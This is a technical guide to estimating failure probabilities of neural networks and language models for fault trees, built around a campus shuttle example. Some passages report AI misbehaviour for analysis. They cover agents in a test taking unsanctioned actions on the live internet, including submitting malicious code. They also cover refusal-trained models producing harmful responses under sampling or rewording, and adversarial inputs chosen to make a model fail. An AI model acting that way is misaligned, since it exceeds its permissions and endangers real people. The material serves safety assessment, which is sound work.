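| 1,000 | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| 3,600 | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 92% |
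| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 62% |

Doubt about whether the encounters are independent makes little difference at first, but as the record without misses grows, confidence that the detector's pfd is below the limit of 10⁻³ peaks and then falls. A detector with a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would have only a 2 percent chance of getting through 20,000 independent encounters without a miss. If the encounters are perfectly correlated, even a detector just above the limit has a 99.9 percent chance of doing so. A longer record without misses is therefore stronger evidence that the encounters are correlated, in which case the pfd could still be above the limit.

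This fall occurs partly because the assessor has stated so little. A much lower pfd would also explain the perfect record, and if the assessor could justify some confidence in 10⁻⁵, the decline would begin later. It would still happen unless the assessor could justify some probability that the pfd is exactly zero. Salako and Zhao consider that reasonable for a simple nuclear protection system, which may contain no faults, but it isn't reasonable for an image network whose developers already know it makes errors.

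Assessors should rule out explanations for a perfect record other than reliability. Salako and Zhao mention tests that happen to be too easy and tests that fail to register errors. On the campus, engineers could replay recordings in which the detector is known to miss someone, and check that the second sensor and the logging software report each miss. They could also spread the encounters over many days and kinds of weather. Both measures give the assessor grounds for a smaller probability of correlation.

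A few failures can help. If outcomes were perfectly correlated, a test would produce all successes or all failures, so a mixed record rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, although this takes many more successes. However, confidence stays at zero if the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation was at least as strong as the belief in the developers' goal.

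The model links each encounter only to the one before it and keeps the strength of that link constant. It cannot represent a detector that does well all summer and badly on November evenings, so the assessor still has to account for seasonal differences through the operational profile.

### After a failure and a fix

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian during the test and the developers fix the cause. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the whole record, counting the failure, and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than discarding the earlier record and restarting the test.

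Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper compares the two kinds of prior under this rule. The aim is a 99 percent probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. The table gives the total number of demands, including the failures.

| Failures so far | Uniform prior | CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 4 | 23,107 | 123,607 |

With the uniform prior, a team that restarted after a failure would need another 4,602 successes. If the failure came on the 100th demand, Littlewood and Wright's rule requires 9,129 more demands, almost twice as many. If it came on the 4,600th, the rule requires 4,629 more, about the same as restarting.

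The CBI column keeps the uniform prior's probabilities for only three intervals, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and assumes nothing about the shape of the curve within each. When there are no failures, this more cautious approach requires about ten times as many demands as the uniform prior does.

CBI also needs at least three intervals once a failure has occurred. With the single belief from the worked example, one failure would reduce the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, whatever came before or after. A prior consistent with that belief can put 90 percent of its probability at a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the other 10 percent near a pfd of 1. To avoid this, the assessor has to justify a lower limit on the pfd as well as an upper one. This is easier for a neural network than for a simple program, because nobody expects the network to be perfect.

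Littlewood and Wright's rule is cautious only if the fix did no harm, which is hard to guarantee when the fix is retraining. Every update also raises the question of whether successes from the old version still count as evidence for the new one. Zhao and colleagues faced this question in their 2019 study of Waymo's self-driving cars, because Waymo kept updating the software during the 51 months of public road tests they studied. They therefore used models that allow reliability to change over time to analyse how often human drivers took over.

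### Where the prior confidence comes from

The most serious objection to using CBI for neural networks is that the result depends heavily on a prior belief that may have little evidence to support it. For conventional software, Salako and Muhammad list sources of evidence such as successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. Analysing the code reveals little about a network whose behaviour depends on its weights. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that assessors still lack a settled way to turn diverse evidence into beliefs, and that claims of very high reliability need beliefs that strongly influence the result.

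CBI protects against an unjustified choice of curve, but not against an error in the stated beliefs, which carries over into the claim. In the shuttle example, 934 encounters supported the claim with 95 percent confidence for an assessor who was 90 percent confident that the developers had met their goal. If the evidence justified only 50 percent confidence in that goal, the same record would support the claim with 68 percent confidence.

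The assessor's belief saves testing only if it comes from evidence other than a preliminary test of the same kind. Such a test would need about 11,500 encounters without a miss to show at 90 percent confidence that N is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, almost four times as many as the zero-failure rule requires for the claim of 10⁻³.

Dong and colleagues present their method of dividing the input space into cells as one source of the prior knowledge that earlier CBI work on vehicles had left open. Where data are sparse, however, the method's estimate can fall far below the held-out test error, so an assessor who based a prior on it would need to set the believed failure probability well above the estimate or state much less confidence in it.

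A developer's history may be a better source. If nine of the developer's last ten detectors met their goals in service, and the new one resembles them, a reviewer can at least examine the basis for using 90 percent. Because ten detectors are a small sample, the assessor should repeat the calculation with 70 and 50 percent. If the claim holds only at 90 percent, the assessor should say so next to the result.

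Another reply to the objection is to claim less at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues. The operator begins with a limited deployment, uses CBI to predict safe operation over a short period ahead, and extends the deployment as evidence accumulates. Given the single belief from the worked example and 1,000 encounters without a miss, the detector has at least a 97.3 percent chance of handling the next day's 200 encounters without a miss. A supervisor could stay on board for that day, and the engineers would then recalculate with 1,200 encounters.

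### What "conservative" covers

The least favourable prior depends on the claim being made. For the probability of a miss in the next encounter after 1,000 successes, it placed the assessor's doubt at a pfd of 1.14 × 10⁻³. For confidence that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, it would place the same doubt just above 5 × 10⁻⁴. Salako and Muhammad therefore call the conservatism of CBI relative rather than absolute. An assessor should decide what to claim before calculating, and should not use one claim's least favourable prior to support a different claim. For N in the shuttle's tree, the relevant claim is the probability of a miss in the next encounter.

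A calculation that assumes independence is also conservative only among priors that share this assumption. Salako and Zhao recommend widening the statistical model one step at a time, as they did with λ, to check whether the claim still holds. If it does, the simpler model was good enough; otherwise, the assessor knows which assumption needs better evidence.

Incomplete test records can also undermine the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only the total of four wrong decisions, the assessor would not know how many were misses. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

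Filling the gap afterwards can be difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, analysts can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary, and have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. The shuttle's operator should store the images and sensor readings from before each stop, and have someone classify every error as a miss or a false alarm while the recordings still exist.

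## Estimating failure probabilities for generative models

The shuttle's detector gives practically the same output every time it receives the same image. A language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone asks again, so its failure probability depends on both the input and the output it happens to generate.

Suppose the campus adds a language model to the shuttle service. The security office writes notices such as "the path behind the library is closed until Friday", and the model turns each notice into a list of paths for the shuttle to avoid. In a fault tree with the top event "the shuttle enters a closed path", one basic event, G, is that the model's output omits a closure. The unit of demand for G is one notice.

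### How a language model samples its output

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then calculates new scores. One unlucky token can therefore change everything that follows.

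For example, suppose the model is choosing between "closed" and "open", and "closed" scores 4.6 points higher. It writes "open" about 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 9 percent at 2, and 0.01 percent at 0.5. The analyst should record the temperature next to G, just as they should record the detector's threshold next to N.

With greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the output can still vary. Computers round their results, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. If the top two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks. *The Token Not Taken*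 (2026) adds that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for any given batch. Users see different outputs because the same request lands in different batches.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the effect with one fixed prompt, the model Qwen3-8B and greedy decoding. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output first differed from that of the prompt run alone at the 58th token. In three other batches, it did not differ. The test shows that the effect exists but does not measure how common it is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured its consequences over 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one model on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

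Engineers should test a model on the same processors, with the same number format and under the same load as in service. If they repeat a request on an idle server, the server may process it in the same kind of batch every time, making the outputs more consistent than they would be in service.

### The failure probability of a single input

Let p(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x, with its weights and settings fixed. Averaging over the operational profile P(x) gives

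pfd = Σ p(x) × P(x).

This is the earlier pfd formula with p(x) in place of w(x), which was 0 or 1 for a deterministic network. Very different models can have the same average. In case A, the model fails 1 percent of the time on every input. In case B, it always fails on 1 percent of inputs and never on the rest.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| pfd | 1% | 1% |
| Ten calls on one random input all fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |
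| At least one of ten calls on one random input fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least one of ten calls on ten different random inputs fails | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The average is sufficient if every demand consists of one call on a fresh input. It isn't sufficient if the system repeats calls. Suppose the shuttle sends each notice to the model twice and avoids every path that appears in either list. A closure goes missing only if both calls omit it, which has the probability

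average of p(x)² = pfd² + variance of p(x).

The probability that both calls fail is 10⁻⁴ in case A and 10⁻² in case B, where the second call gives no protection. An analyst who placed the two calls under an AND gate and multiplied their failure probabilities would get 10⁻⁴ in both cases.

Real models can fall between the two cases. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to the model Qwen 2.5 7B and had an automated grader judge whether each response was unsafe. They collected 5 responses per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same, 7.50 and 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled. The table compares their counts with those the two extreme cases would produce at that rate.

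| | Prompts that failed at least once in 5 responses | In 150 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails equally often (as in A) | about 1,840 | all 5,694 |
| Some prompts always fail, the rest never (as in B) | about 430 | about 430 |
| Observed | 771 | 1,554 |

Five responses were therefore enough to estimate the average over these prompts but not to identify the prompts that can fail. A prompt that fails 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of producing five responses without a failure.

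### How many inputs and how many repeats

Suppose the engineers test n random notices and generate k outputs for each. The variance of the measured failure share is

(V₁ + V₂/k) / n,

where V₁ is the variance of p(x) between notices and V₂ is the average of p(x) × (1 − p(x)), the randomness within a notice. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which collected eight responses to each of 200 prompts from each of four models, makes the same point: more repeats shrink only the second term.

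The ratio ρ = V₁/(V₁ + V₂) is the correlation between two outputs for the same notice. It is 0 in case A and 1 in case B. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), k outputs for one input are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten outputs are worth 1.8, and a million are worth less than two. If new notices are freely available, the engineers should generate only one output per notice.

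New notices do cost something, because someone has to write them and establish the correct list of paths. If a notice costs c₁ and an output costs c₂, a budget C pays for n = C/(c₁ + kc₂) notices. The variance is then proportional to (c₁ + kc₂)(V₁ + V₂/k), which is smallest at

k = √((c₁/c₂) × (V₂/V₁)).

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a typical V₂/V₁ of 0.28 for models that write code. At that ratio, generating repeated outputs for the same problem becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an output, and five outputs per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much. If a campus notice cost 20 times as much as an output, the engineers should generate two or three outputs per notice.

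Engineers need a stricter rule for tests without failures. The probability that k outputs for a random notice are all correct is the average of (1 − p(x))ᵏ, which can be as low as (1 − pfd)ᵏ, in case A, or as high as 1 − pfd, in case B. An engineer who doesn't know which case applies has to assume B, where repeated outputs for the same notice add no evidence. To claim with 95 percent confidence that G is below 10⁻³, the engineer therefore needs to test 2,995 different notices, regardless of the number of outputs per notice. If the engineer generated ten outputs for each of 300 notices, a model with a pfd of 10⁻³ could pass 74 percent of the time.

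If the shuttle queries the model twice per notice, the engineers should run the two-query procedure once on each of the 2,995 notices and count the notices for which both lists omit a closure, so that they don't have to assume anything about V₁. Repeating the test many times on a single notice is useful if that notice is important by itself, for example because the office sends it every Monday. It takes 299 correct outputs in a row to show at 95 percent confidence that the model fails on that notice less than 1 percent of the time.

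### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators who treat repeated outputs for the same input as independent report error bars that are too narrow. They can correct this with clustered standard errors, which treat all the outputs for one input as a single group. If every input has the same number of outputs, the clustered standard error is the standard deviation of the inputs' failure shares divided by √n, where n is the number of inputs.

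For 200 notices with eight outputs each, a failure share of 5 percent and a ρ of 0.5, the ordinary standard error would be 0.54 percentage points and the clustered one 1.16. Miller derived the method for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the ordinary ones. Different notices with a common source, such as the same building site, should also share a cluster.

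The standard error is a poor measure of the uncertainty in an estimate of G when failures are few. If no output fails, the standard error is zero, even though the test hasn't proved that the model never fails. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) argues more generally against intervals based on the normal approximation in small tests. The exact binomial bound, calculated with one result per notice, avoids the problem.

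### Rare outputs for a given input

Some failures are too rare to estimate by simply repeating a test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent. Testing only the greedy output would therefore have missed most of the requests that can produce a harmful response under sampling.

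To reduce the number of outputs, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and corrected for the alteration:

p(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ z(i) × P(output i from the original) / P(output i from the copy).

Here z(i) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio corrects for uneven selection, just as weighting did for the shuttle's test recordings. The estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary outputs. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a campus that rents a model over the internet usually can't use it.

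Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to provoke failures. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording. A value of p(x) for one wording can therefore be almost useless for another with the same meaning, so the shuttle's test should include notices from everyone who writes them, with their usual abbreviations and spelling mistakes.

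### Forecasting failures over many inputs

A test of 1,000 notices probably won't include the worst of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the inputs with the highest failure probabilities. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Measure or calculate p(x) for each test input.
2. Convert each value into the score −log(−log p(x)).
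3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of how rare such inputs are.
4. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in service.

In a toy example, one notice in a hundred has a p(x) above 10⁻⁴, and one in a thousand has a p(x) above 10⁻³. The magnitude of the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of notices, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The forecast p(x) is therefore about 6 × 10⁻³ for the worst of 10,000 notices and about 2 × 10⁻² for the worst of 100,000. Engineers can use these values to estimate the chance of at least one failure in service, 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)).

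Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly using the probability of one specific answer as a stand-in for any harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low. An error of that size may be acceptable to a developer deciding which model needs more testing, but in a fault tree it could change which cut set dominates. Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests in service would come from the same distribution as the test requests.

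Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen requests, but their test was easier than it seems. They split the 7,725 reworded requests into two groups at random, so most of the unseen requests had a close paraphrase in the other group. The results are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for requests on new subjects.

### Low-probability estimation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the opposite situation, in which the output is deterministic and only the input is random. They asked how often a small model would choose a particular token when its input tokens were drawn at random from a known distribution. By running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, they found tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then tested how well each estimation method could recover these probabilities using only 65,536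 runs, in which random sampling would usually not produce the token at all.

Two of the methods searched for inputs that lead to the token and corrected the estimate for the search, as in importance sampling. Another recorded the model's internal values just before the output, split each record into two parts and recombined parts from different records. This turns n records into n² artificial ones, but the method is correct only if the two parts are independent. The search methods were more accurate on average, and both approaches beat random sampling.

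Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that the search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination avoided zeros but usually overestimated the probabilities. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ might become eight steps, each with a one-in-ten probability given the step before. This method was less biased, but some of its estimates were far too low because it relied on an imperfect statistical model of the internal values.

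Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. In a fault tree, an estimate of zero is the worst outcome, because it removes every cut set that contains the event. The analyst should replace a zero estimate with an upper bound, and may prefer a method that tends to overestimate. For now, these methods apply only to single tokens from models with at most four layers, so they can't supply a value for G.

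### Replaying real use

Developers of large models can also estimate failure frequencies directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replay earlier conversations using a new model and count its failures before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models, and that for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before seeing data from actual use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a method based on deliberately difficult prompts.

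The direction of a change does not yet give a value for a basic event, but the design resembles the shuttle's replay of recorded encounters and has the same limit. Even if one model handled 1.3 million independent conversations without a failure, the record would support only the claim that the pfd is below 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, at 95 percent confidence. OpenAI therefore recommends targeted tests for severe risks that are very rare in use.

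### Failure frequencies of agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or using websites. Replaying its work is harder because each step depends on the state of files and outside services. Evaluators therefore often report a frequency per run, where a run is one complete attempt at a task.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be 4.5 to 14.4 percent. But the total combines seven models, and AISI's counts imply very different frequencies:

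| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled 8 percent averages over the models AISI chose, so it doesn't describe any single model. Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

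These figures could inform a fault tree for a testing laboratory that runs the same challenge under the same conditions. The basic event would be "the agent takes an unsanctioned action on the internet during a run", with a separate value for each model. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within its rules. The figures therefore don't give the probability of the same event in a commercial product with its filters on.

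The 122 runs also provide little evidence about other tasks, because all of them attempted versions of one challenge. They resemble repeats on one input, so they estimate p(x) for that challenge rather than an average over the tasks that agents receive. An unsanctioned action is a different event from harm. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because a person refused to accept malicious code that an agent had submitted. In a fault tree, that person's review is a separate safeguard, and an AND gate joins its failure to the agent's action.

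### Errors of automated graders

Tests with thousands of outputs usually rely on a program, often another language model, to decide which outputs are failures. If the grader flags a share s of the real failures and a share f of the correct outputs, it reports a failure share of

s × pfd + f × (1 − pfd).

With a pfd of 10⁻³, an s of 0.76 and an f of 0.01, the reported share is 1.1 percent, almost eleven times the true value. More than nine in ten of the reported failures are false alarms.

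Broadwater and Broadwater had a person check 200 of their grader's decisions, and the person agreed with 80 percent of them. The published percentages correspond to 73 failures that the grader caught, 23 that it missed, 17 false alarms and 87 correct passes. The grader therefore caught 76 percent of the failures (s) and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the correct responses (f). But an f of 16 percent can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the grader flagged only 7.5 percent of all the responses from Qwen. The checked responses evidently included a larger share of doubtful cases than the benchmark as a whole. Using this f to correct the overall result would give a negative failure probability.

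False alarms also accumulate over repeats. If a grader wrongly flags one correct output in a thousand, 14 percent of prompts on which the model never fails will have at least one apparent failure in 150 outputs. So some of the additional prompts that failed in the longer test may be grading errors. With a second model, only 3.8 percent of the prompts that had passed the short test failed the long one, which suggests that the rate of random false alarms was well below one in a thousand, at least for that model.

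For G, people should review every output the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes. Reviewing the flagged outputs removes most false alarms. If the review shows that the grader catches 76 percent of omitted closures, a test without failures needs about 3,940 notices instead of 2,995. Grading each output several times would help only with the grader's random errors. A grader that misreads a common abbreviation will misread it every time, and if it is built on the same model as the one under test, both may make that mistake on the same notice.

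### Inputs chosen by an adversary

All these estimates assume that inputs come from a stable operational profile. Someone who wants the shuttle to enter a closed path would look for a notice with a high p(x) and send it until it works. If the best notice they find has a p(x) of 1 percent, 300 attempts give them a 95 percent chance of success. A low average p(x) over ordinary notices does not limit this probability.

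Testing a model against a fixed set of known attacks measures the share that succeed. That share can be used to compare how well models resist those attacks, but it is not a probability of failure on demand (pfd), because attackers change their methods when a defence works. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also cover only adversaries who do not adapt to the model.

The analyst should give such inputs their own branch in the tree and assume that the model fails once a malicious notice reaches it. The branch then depends on whether the notice can reach the model. The campus could accept notices only from verified staff accounts and have a person confirm any change that reopens a path. Limiting the number of attempts could also help against a notice that succeeds once in a hundred tries, but not against one that succeeds every time.

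## Keeping the estimate valid through updates and drift

A tested value of N describes one version of the detector during one period of service. It can go out of date when engineers retrain the network, when a new building changes who walks along the route, or when the campus changes its rules about when the shuttle must stop. Someone therefore has to decide how long the value may stay in the fault tree and what evidence a new value will need.

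### What changes in the formula

In the formula pfd = Σ w(x) × P(x), P is the operational profile, and w(x) is 1 wherever the network's output f(x) differs from the correct output g(x). Pai assumes that f and g are fixed, but in service f, g and P can all change.

| Change | Example on the campus | Term that changes | Old evidence that remains useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights or software | Engineers retrain the detector | f(x), and so w(x) | The profile and the labelled recordings |
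| New operational profile | A nursery school opens beside the route | P(x) | Miss rates for conditions already tested |
| New correct outputs | The shuttle must now also brake for people standing at the kerb | g(x), and so w(x) | The recordings, after relabelling |

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A change in that relation is easy to overlook because the network and its inputs can stay the same. For example, the language model that reads closure notices may have learned which path lies "behind the library". If the library moves, the same notice requires a different list of paths, and the model's previous output is no longer correct.

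None of these changes resembles hardware wear, because no term in the formula depends on the network's age. An update can raise or lower the pfd immediately, and engineers can undo it by reinstalling the old version. The closest case is wear in another component, such as a camera lens that slowly gets scratched, which changes the images and therefore P(x).

### Pooling two versions

Suppose version 1 of the detector missed 10 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters, and version 2 has missed 10 in 10,000. The operator adds up the records:

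(10 + 10) / (100,000 + 10,000) = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

Version 2, the only one still in service, has an observed failure share of 10⁻³, which is 5.5 times the pooled value. With H and B unchanged, the tree would give 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ failures to brake per encounter using the pooled value, instead of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The larger sample makes the wrong value look more precise. The 95 percent interval is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the pooled data and 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ for version 2 alone, so the two do not overlap. If both versions had the same pfd, the chance of at least 10 of the 20 misses falling in version 2's share of the encounters would be about 3 in a million.

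More data corrects the error very slowly. If version 2 continues to miss one pedestrian in a thousand, the pooled value takes 80,000 encounters, or 400 days of service, to reach even half of the correct one. The same error occurs if an operator pools records from before and after a change of profile, or from shuttles that run different versions.

### New errors behind a better average

Even if an update improves the average, the new version may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. Machine learning researchers call these cases negative flips, and the opposite cases positive flips. If both versions face the same inputs, then

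new pfd = old pfd + share of negative flips − share of positive flips.

The change in average performance after an update shows only the difference between the share of samples the update corrects and the share it newly gets wrong, called negative flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates that change overall performance by the same amount, although one causes negative flips on 1 of 10 samples and the other on 3 of 10.

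Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that learned additional classes. They measured negative flips, which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. In one ImageNet update without any countermeasure, the error on the original classes fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent, but 6.14 percent of all images in those classes were negative flips. More than a quarter of the new model's errors on those classes were therefore new. Adding classes is a larger change than a routine retraining, and Ricci and colleagues consider negative flips most likely when classes are added. Their training method reduced the flips in another ImageNet update from 9.15 to about 6 percent.

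Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each of five updates caused 10 to 17 negative flips among the 43 to 125 programming problems that the old version had solved, a loss of at least 8 percent each time. In another test, an old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

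Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of disagreement between the two versions helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No measure was best for every update. An engineer therefore cannot rely on retesting only the cases where the old detector was unsure.

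An update may also change another component and leave the network as it was. *RAGFlip* (2026) looks for individual queries that get worse results after engineers replace the search component in a system that searches a collection of documents. On the shuttle, new tracking software could similarly worsen results in individual cases.

If the average in the formula really is lower, then N is lower, even with the new errors. But those errors can still raise the probability of the top event if they occur where the other safeguard is weak. Suppose again that the laser stop fails in 10 percent of encounters on rainy nights and in 0.8 percent of all other encounters.

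| Condition | Share of encounters | Old miss rate | New miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dry night | 8% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rainy night | 2% | 3.3 × 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻² |

The update lowers the average, N, from 1.0 × 10⁻³ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the probability that the detector and the laser stop both fail rises from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the new version is worse on the nights when the laser stop is least reliable. An engineer who compared only the averages would miss this increase and approve the update.

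### Evidence from the previous version

Starting again from zero after every update is expensive, so operators would like to count the old version's record. A "proven in use" argument treats past operation as evidence about future safety. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They suggest this may be too strict, because experience with a slightly different system is still relevant, though less so. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) notes in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that some standards and guidelines permit evidence from before a change but do not specify how much weight to give it.

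The simplest approach is to use the assessor's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that this is optimistic even if the new system is certain to be better. Suppose, for example, that the old detector's pfd was equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹, and that the new detector's pfd is 10⁻⁴ in the first case and 10⁻³ in the second. The new detector then handles 1,000 encounters without a miss. An assessor who reuses the old prior concludes that 10⁻¹ is now practically impossible and reports 10⁻⁴. But the new detector's pfd could be 10⁻³, and a detector with that pfd passes the test 37 percent of the time. The correct posterior mean is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴.

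Even a small doubt about the improvement can dominate the result. If the old pfd is known to be p and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new version is no worse, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that the expected pfd before testing could be as high as

1 − (1 − p) × c.

With p = 10⁻⁴ and c = 0.99, the formula gives about 0.01, a hundred times the old value. It assumes that in the remaining 1 percent of cases the new version fails every time, which a modest test soon rules out.

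The exact form of the belief also matters. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that each version has a pfd of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, and 95 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old. The assessor wants to claim that the new version's pfd is at most 10⁻³. With no encounters yet on the new version, the conservative Bayesian formula of Salako and colleagues gives these results:

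| Encounters without a miss on the old version | Confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 24% |

Further operation of the old version without failures lowers confidence in the new one. The assessor left a 5 percent chance that the new version is worse, without saying under what circumstances. In the least favourable case, the old version is excellent and the new one has a failure probability just above 10⁻³. A longer record without failures makes it more likely that the old version is excellent, which gives this case more weight.

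Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid the problem by requiring a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be 95 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's pfd was. As the old version's perfect record grows, confidence in the new version approaches 95 percent. In the shuttle example from the discussion of CBI, an assessor with 70 percent prior confidence needed 2,620 encounters without a miss. With 90 percent confidence in unconditional improvement and a very long perfect record on the old version, the assessor would need only 934. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, also find that old evidence helps most while experience with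 the new version is limited.

Adding a second, independent laser stop could justify this belief because, unless the design has mistakes such as false signals between the devices, it can only reduce the set of encounters in which the shuttle fails to brake. The belief is much harder to justify for a retrained network. A better old version leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to lose, so an assessor can hardly claim the same chance of improvement however good the old version was. These formulas also assume that neither version has failed, which is untrue of a detector with 10 recorded misses.

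For an image detector, engineers can use the old record more directly by replaying the recorded encounters through the new version and counting the negative flips. The new pfd exceeds the old one by at most the share of negative flips. If 100,000 independent encounters are replayed without a negative flip, the increase is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ at 95 percent confidence. In the pooling example, replaying version 1's encounters should have revealed about 90 flips or more before version 2 entered service.

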